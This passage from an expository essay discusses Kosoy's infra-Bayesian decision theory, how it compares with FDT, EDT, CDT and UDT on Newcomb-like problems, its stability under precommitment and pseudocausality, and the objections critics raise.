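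This happens because DDT treats a contradiction as having zero loss, so its advice depends on how far the real outcomes are from zero. Kosoy suggests that this dependence might be an unavoidable result of learning, where bounds on losses matter, but says she isn't ready to argue for this.

She also considers adding an ever larger constant. In the limit, for problems that come from FDT, an agent ignores any forecast that it has any chance of contradicting. This idealised version doesn't depend on the constant, and in any stable problem every policy it recommends is optimal by FDT's standard, even if the problem isn't repeated. But she thinks it is incompatible with learning because it can jump when a probability changes slightly. In the same example, the worst-case loss of leaving the small box is 0.001 if the predictor has any chance of error and 0.999 if it has none. An agent could never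 learn from experience which case it was in.

Judging by the worst case also has a practical drawback. It protects an agent from a bad prior, but the agent can't take full advantage of a good one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measures both effects using two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the better machine occasionally costs the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, while a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that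 knew this.

### Judging a theory by whether it wants to bind itself

Kosoy uses FDT as the standard of correct advice, although she also thinks it is ill-defined in a deeper sense. Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT, acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full specification will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. It is hard to see how agreement with a theory that is not fully specified could count in DDT's favour.

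In reply, she proposes a test that can be stated without reference to FDT. A precommitment game is a decision problem with an added earlier stage in which the agent can bind itself to a policy. A theory is stable under precommitment in a game if, by the theory's own standard, the agent does at least as well by not binding itself.

EDT fails this test in XOR blackmail. Before any letter could arrive, an owner who expects to pay would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, since this would lower her average loss from $10,990 to $10,000. CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that could bind itself before the prediction would spend up to $999,000 to become a one-boxer.

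Kosoy proves that EDT passes in every formally causal precommitment game. CDT passes if a commitment affects the outcome only through the agent's later choices. She found a mistake in her first treatment of CDT and replaced it with one based on causal graphs. The idealised version of DDT passes in every pseudocausal game, and she expects a similar result for ordinary DDT with repetition. When a game meets her condition for EDT or CDT, its translation into DDT's terms is pseudocausal, and ordinary DDT passes there even without repetition.

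This is a better argument than agreement with FDT, because it judges each theory by its own standard. But causal decision theorists who approve of becoming a one-boxer before the forecast, though not of taking one box afterwards, may not regard failure as a defect. In their view, an agent that would pay to bind itself is in an unfortunate situation, but its theory is still correct.

### The problems left out

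DDT's guarantees don't cover unstable problems such as transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor that predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. DDT is merely indifferent in that problem, but Kosoy says that in a variant it strictly prefers a policy that is worse by FDT's standards.

She thinks pseudocausality should be part of the standard for fair problems. It requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero. A real agent is never certain what problem it faces, so if it sees something its hypothesis rules out, it should conclude that the hypothesis is false. A learning agent has to work this way, but an agent following UDT would keep to a policy that was best under a hypothesis it has just refuted.

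One critic replies that a learning agent should learn to solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible. Her argument is persuasive for a perfect predictor, and it excludes few problems, since the slightest chance that the predictor errs makes the problem pseudocausal again. But the argument assumes that we should judge a decision theory by what an agent could learn, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not require.

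Pseudocausality is also no longer quite the right condition in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel that Kosoy discusses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A physicalist agent would leave the small box in a simple repeated version of the excluded problem. But it may disagree with UDT if it has to press one of two buttons before facing Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. UDT recommends one box. The physicalist agent may take both, because it doesn't regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as really itself, and so can't predict what that version would do.

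Other critics question what the mathematics adds. One reviewer spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism and found surprisingly few results, though they were impressive for the work of essentially two people. The reviewer also doubted that real agents are close enough to any idealised model for such theorems to apply to them. For example, understanding better how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ wouldn't have helped British generals predict what Napoleon would do.

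An earlier version of the theory gave contradictory branches an infinite reward so that a pessimistic agent would ignore them. The critic also objected that we could simply cross those branches out, and that the theory only returns what the theorist has put in. Kosoy replies that contributions make the infinite reward unnecessary, and that the real test is whether an agent can learn to do well in such problems. The objection is right about a single round of Newcomb's problem, where the theorist has already specified what follows from each policy. It is less convincing for XOR blackmail, where the agent starts with two distributions and finds the better policy without being told which distribution goes with that policy.
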